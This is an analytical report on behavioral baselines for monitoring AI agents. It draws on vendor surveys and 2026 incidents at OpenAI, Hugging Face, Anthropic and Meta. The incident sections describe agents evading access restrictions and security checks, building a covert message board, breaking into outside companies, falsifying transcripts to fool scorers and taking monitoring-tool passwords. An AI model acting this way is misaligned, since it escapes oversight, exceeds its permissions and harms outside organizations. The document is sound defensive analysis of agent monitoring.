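Behavioral monitoring is now routine for human accounts. Abnormal AI, which sells software for it, surveyed security professionals for a report published in November 2026. More than 81 percent said their organizations relied on the method to a major or extensive degree, and 76.2 percent kept baselines for how users sign in, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to using baselines more widely.

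One healthcare security leader gave an example of both problems. An authorized user might open the organization's systems several times in three months and then not again for six months or a year. Software that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag this person for doing routine work.

False alarms take up investigators' time. Just over half of the respondents said their organizations typically needed at least four hours to get from detecting an anomaly to finishing the investigation and repairs. If each alert takes four hours of one analyst's time, an agency with ten analysts working eight-hour days can close 20 alerts a day. If the agency has 10,000 employees, the analysts will fall behind when its software flags more than one employee in 500 each day.

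Agents make this problem much worse. If the agency's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day, the same ten analysts can investigate only one task in 5,000, even if they stop investigating people.

Abnormal AI's survey covers how widely organizations use baselines and what they think of them, but not how many insiders the baselines have caught. A security team can easily mistake wide use or a good opinion of baselines for evidence that they catch insiders, since a month without alerts looks the same whether there were no insiders or the software missed them.

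### What changes when the account belongs to an agent

Some automated accounts are easier to predict than any person. A service account that runs a backup at 2 a.m. every night, for example, has an almost perfect baseline. That may be why about 72 percent of the respondents thought they were better prepared to detect unusual behavior from non-human accounts than from people, even though only about half kept baselines for service accounts or AI agents.

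An AI agent uses a machine account but doesn't follow a fixed routine, because it chooses its own steps. It may open a system that the person who assigned the task never uses. It has no working hours, so a login at 3 a.m. is not a warning sign, and a sudden burst of activity may just be the start of a job.

Many agents also do not exist long enough to have a history. The security chief of a software company told Abnormal AI's researchers about AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. His team might see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent had produced it, especially if another agent had created that agent for a single job. Microsoft's Sentinel needs at least ten days of activity for a personal baseline. For an agent that lasts 30 seconds, a security team would have to pool the records of every instance with the same weights, instructions and job, and compare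 the new instance with those records.

Pooling records works only if the team knows which ones belong together. A baseline that mixes an employee's actions with her agent's does not describe the normal behavior of either. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* cites a survey commissioned by the security company Aembit in which 68 percent of organizations could not accurately distinguish AI agents' activity from people's.

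The hardest change is that each new task can redefine what is normal for an agent. Simon Hunt, chief product officer at Securonix, which sells behavioral analytics, gives the example of an agent that reads a few internal documents and writes summaries for one team. If it suddenly retrieves far more sensitive data from unfamiliar places, the security team should want to know why. Hunt accepts that the reason may be misuse, an attacker, gradual changes to the configuration, or a new use for the agent.

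The log records only that the agent opened a file, not why. The agent's assignment may explain the reason, as a personnel record sometimes does for a person. An agency should therefore keep every agent's work orders with its activity logs, in a format that lets software compare the two.

An agent's permissions also change. An Exabeam contributor to TechRadar points out that an agent built to retrieve information may later gain permission to trigger business processes with much larger consequences. After each such change, the old baseline reflects how the agent behaved when it could do less.

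Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ thinks an outside attacker working through an AI agent might behave much like one of the organization's own agents pushing against its limits, according to IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*. To tell them apart, he would examine what happened before and after the suspicious access, since an intruder usually has to secure a foothold or gain extra privileges before moving to other systems. In the same article, Brian Golumbeck of the consultancy Optiv suggests giving the agent a defined scope and stopping it or asking a person whenever it tries to go outside that scope.

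Golumbeck's approach depends on a written rule and Baker's on recognizing the usual order of an attack, so neither needs a record of the agent's earlier behavior. Neither would catch an agent that misuses its access without exceeding it.

### What security teams report about their agents

The November report drew on a survey of 525 cybersecurity professionals at organizations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining 'normal' agent behavior*. Abnormal AI announced that 46 percent called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing normal behavior for agents. About two in five rated their organizations very or extremely effective.

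That leaves only about one respondent in seven in between, which is strange for a self-assessment, because people usually choose answers near the middle of such a scale. The most likely explanation is that the respondents were thinking of different agents. A team whose only agent summarizes documents for one department can honestly report a good baseline, while a team with hundreds of coding agents can't. Respondents may also disagree about what counts as effective, since a team can have a well-defined baseline that has never caught anything.

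The survey found alarm about baselines and plans to spend money on them, both of which benefit its sponsor. Asked where their organizations would invest most in behavioral monitoring over the next two years, 43 percent of respondents chose agents and 14 percent chose API integrations, the connections through which programs exchange data. The sponsor's interest is no reason to dismiss the results, but an agency shouldn't treat 46 percent as a measurement of how often baselines fail.

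Other surveys, most of them also connected to security vendors, found the same gap between general confidence and specific ability. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* covers a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 professionals, commissioned by the vendor Token Security.

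| Respondents | General claim | More specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 decision-makers | 84% can see how AI systems access data | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| 418 professionals | 68% are confident that they can monitor agents | 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about |
| 525 professionals | 87% have baselining mostly or comprehensively in operation | 46% are not at all effective at it for agents |

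An agent that nobody knows about has no behavioral baseline and no rules covering it. Patricia Titus, an executive at Abnormal AI, blames the lack of an agent inventory for much of the trouble her company's survey found. Only 21 percent of organizations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring agents, so old agents can keep their passwords long after people have forgotten what the agents were for.

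Tracing an agent's actions afterwards is no easier. Salt Labs, part of another vendor, surveyed more than 380 professionals. Only 12.5 percent could consistently follow an agent's path from instruction to outcome, and more than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what an agent had done the day before. Only 17.5 percent could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly.

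In a Salt Labs survey of 1,100 decision-makers, half had confirmed or suspected an agent action in the past year that was not intended, expected or authorized. That figure includes mere suspicions and actions that were only unexpected, though ITPro describes it as agents "going rogue on a massive scale". The specific incidents are more informative. About a quarter of respondents had seen each of three kinds of incident: an agent connecting to a system without security approval, reaching data it should not have seen, and starting an action nobody had approved.

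Recognizing any of these requires a list of what the agent may do rather than a baseline. Yet respondents chose such a list least often when asked for their two main controls, even though most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio thinks organizations hesitate to restrict a useful new agent, plan to do so once they understand it better, and rarely do. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, only 11 percent of respondents automatically blocked an agent that exceeded its scope, while 24 percent required just a log entry.

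All these figures are people's opinions of their own defenses. Measuring how well baselines work would require planting misbehaving agents among honest ones, as researchers planted faults in models to test auditors, and counting how many of each the monitor flagged. The incidents at AI developers are a poor substitute for that experiment, but the agents involved did break the rules.

### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

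On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built to work by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two episodes. In the first, staff asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the benchmark came with instructions to post results on the public site GitHub. The model followed those instructions, spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, and published its work.

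In the second episode, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and tried to retrieve them. A security check blocked the attempt. The model then disguised what it was doing to get past the check, and stated this purpose in its comments to the user.

Both episodes involved broken rules, so staff could recognize them without a baseline. A baseline could still have helped with the first, because earlier models had given up on publishing when they met the same restriction. This model tried repeatedly for an hour before it broke the rule. Those attempts are one of the few precursors in the 2026 cases, and recognizing them as a warning sign depends on comparing the model with its predecessors instead of with its own past.

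OpenAI noticed both problems during limited and monitored use, but does not say when. It closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Several later record-setting entries credit the model's method, so others benefited from the unauthorized disclosure. If the result had been classified, an agency would also have had no way to retrieve it.

OpenAI concluded that its controls should have evaluated the whole sequence of actions instead of single actions. It built a monitor that checks a session as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer, so at least part of the problem was drift within a task.

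OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It doesn't report the number of cases or the false alarm rate, though it admits that the first version interrupted too much.

The label "low severity" may also understate some of the missed cases. In one, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without a good reason. It tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. If a network administrator had done this, an adjudicator would probably not call it minor. In another case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and only a timeout prevented this.

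When OpenAI published this account, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring limited access several weeks earlier. That record covered internal use, where the new monitor was running, but not OpenAI's research tests, where other agents had already done far more damage.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

That July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents had no direct internet access. Each was supposed to work alone, but agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal server that supplied them with software. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and July 13. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

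METR, which evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it supplied free computing and could remove confidential material. The investigators had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The totals are therefore better evidence than the finer classifications.

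The first signs came two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, on May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that it could not complete because the task depended on files on the internet. The agent tried to break into the software server and failed. On May 12, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own.

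People or software then noticed something on at least five occasions.

| Date | What someone noticed | Kind of sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Staff saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | Broken rule | The activity continued |
| June 27 | A security tool reported a port sweep, a search for machines that accept connections | Known attack pattern | Staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
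| July 5 | The server had failed after heavy use by agents | Departure from normal service | Staff found the compromise, rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Damage to an outsider | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual activity by internal accounts | Departure from normal activity | Staff stopped the evaluation and found the link the next day |

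OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first breach of Hugging Face and 69 days after the first note. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on the signs, and the table supports that reading. The monitoring produced an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach. Staff correctly traced the alert to its source but decided the source was acceptable.

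OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons for that decision, but a port sweep may have looked normal because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like an attacker. A behavioral baseline for ExploitGym would have had the same weakness, since the test involves scanning and exploitation. It would have been more useful to check whether the agents had attacked anything outside their assigned target, which requires a rule about targets.

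OpenAI made a different mistake in its early July repair. It removed the shared password, blocked the weak points it had found and reported a flaw to the server's maker. But the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the message board, and the evaluation resumed with agents that had the same dispositions. Within two days of the rebuild, the agents had made a new board and reached the internet again. Some of them came from the research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. An employer who caught someone exploiting a security weakness would fix it, but would also consider whether that person should keep their access.

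The July 19 alert that led to the discovery concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, which had no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The alert looks like a success for anomaly detection because it reported unusual activity, but it would not have gone off if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone. Hugging Face would probably have made the connection eventually, because it had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

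### Which signs could have come earlier

The most useful predictor of trouble was the task. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board. A task in the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

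OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. As in the experiments with threatened replacement, the pressure came from the developer, who could have known about it in advance. A developer can see that an agent has spent hours on a problem every earlier model failed, even without knowing what the agent is thinking. If OpenAI had focused on agents working on unsolved tasks, it could have covered most of the discussed tasks by monitoring about a fifth of the evaluation. However, it worked this out after the incident, and the same approach might cover a smaller share of the tasks in the next one.

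Comparing agents with their peers might also have helped. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents launched in the experiments used the board, which set them apart from the rest. The agents' tasks also differed, which makes peer comparison more useful here than in a fleet that does identical work. Comparing board users with one another would have become less useful by the hour, because by the afternoon of July 11 most of the agents active on the board had joined the attack.

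The agents also wrote down what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognized the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than research tests. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the reasoning was explicit, but OpenAI improved its searches with hindsight and gives no false alarm rate for ordinary research work.

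An earlier alert would also have needed a better response than the one in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This change may matter more than the new monitor, because somebody received a warning on June 27 and the evaluation continued.

Monitoring is also less reliable when agents can tamper with the evidence. METR's investigators found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale, because the agents believed an automated scorer would read them. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different records, but either way an agency should store its logs where agents cannot reach them. On July 19 the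 agents also obtained passwords for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, so the tool needs protection too.

The accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI presents the break-in mainly as cheating, with agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In both explanations, the agents were trying to pass a test. Some 700 agents attacked another company, and an investigator looking for greed, resentment or a foreign handler would have found none of them.

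### Cases at Anthropic and Meta

Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta each said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic disclosed this on July 30. Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. So at least some of the activity was about three months old or more when the public learned of it, although Anthropic may have known sooner.

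These breaches violated the simple rule that a test should not touch a real organization's systems. A misconfigured evaluation makes such violations harder to spot, because the agents' traffic to outsiders may look like part of the exercise. The developer also has to check its own setup before blaming the model, which may have had no way to tell that a target was real.

### What these cases say about always-misaligned models

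None of the incidents shows that a model was always misaligned, though the Hugging Face case comes closest. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from training and found that the research model had increasingly learned to probe and exploit its environment. Training sometimes rewarded it for doing so. During one training run, the total rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. A monitor that counted incidents without grading their severity would have missed this increase.

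The model therefore drifted during training, before the July evaluation began. A baseline started on July 7 would have included about a day of records before the new board appeared. Comparing checkpoints would have worked much better, but only the developer could have done it.

That still doesn't show a lasting hostile goal. The research model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and its worst conduct depended on impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software of a commercial product could reduce its tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1 percent of the original level. The tendency may be weak, or it may stay dormant under those instructions and return under others.

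According to The Decoder, METR says that to settle such questions, independent researchers would need to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Researchers could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior disappears. The six-day investigation did not cover training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, or the company's response, so much of the evidence about how the disposition arose comes from OpenAI alone.

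All of these cases also come from developers' own tests and internal use. They became known because the agents did conspicuous things. One model published its work on a public site, and others overloaded a server and broke into a company that investigated. A customer's agent that quietly copied a few extra files on every job would have left none of these traces. Only 12.5 percent of Salt Labs' respondents could follow an agent's actions from start to finish, so most organizations would struggle to find such an agent even if they suspected it.
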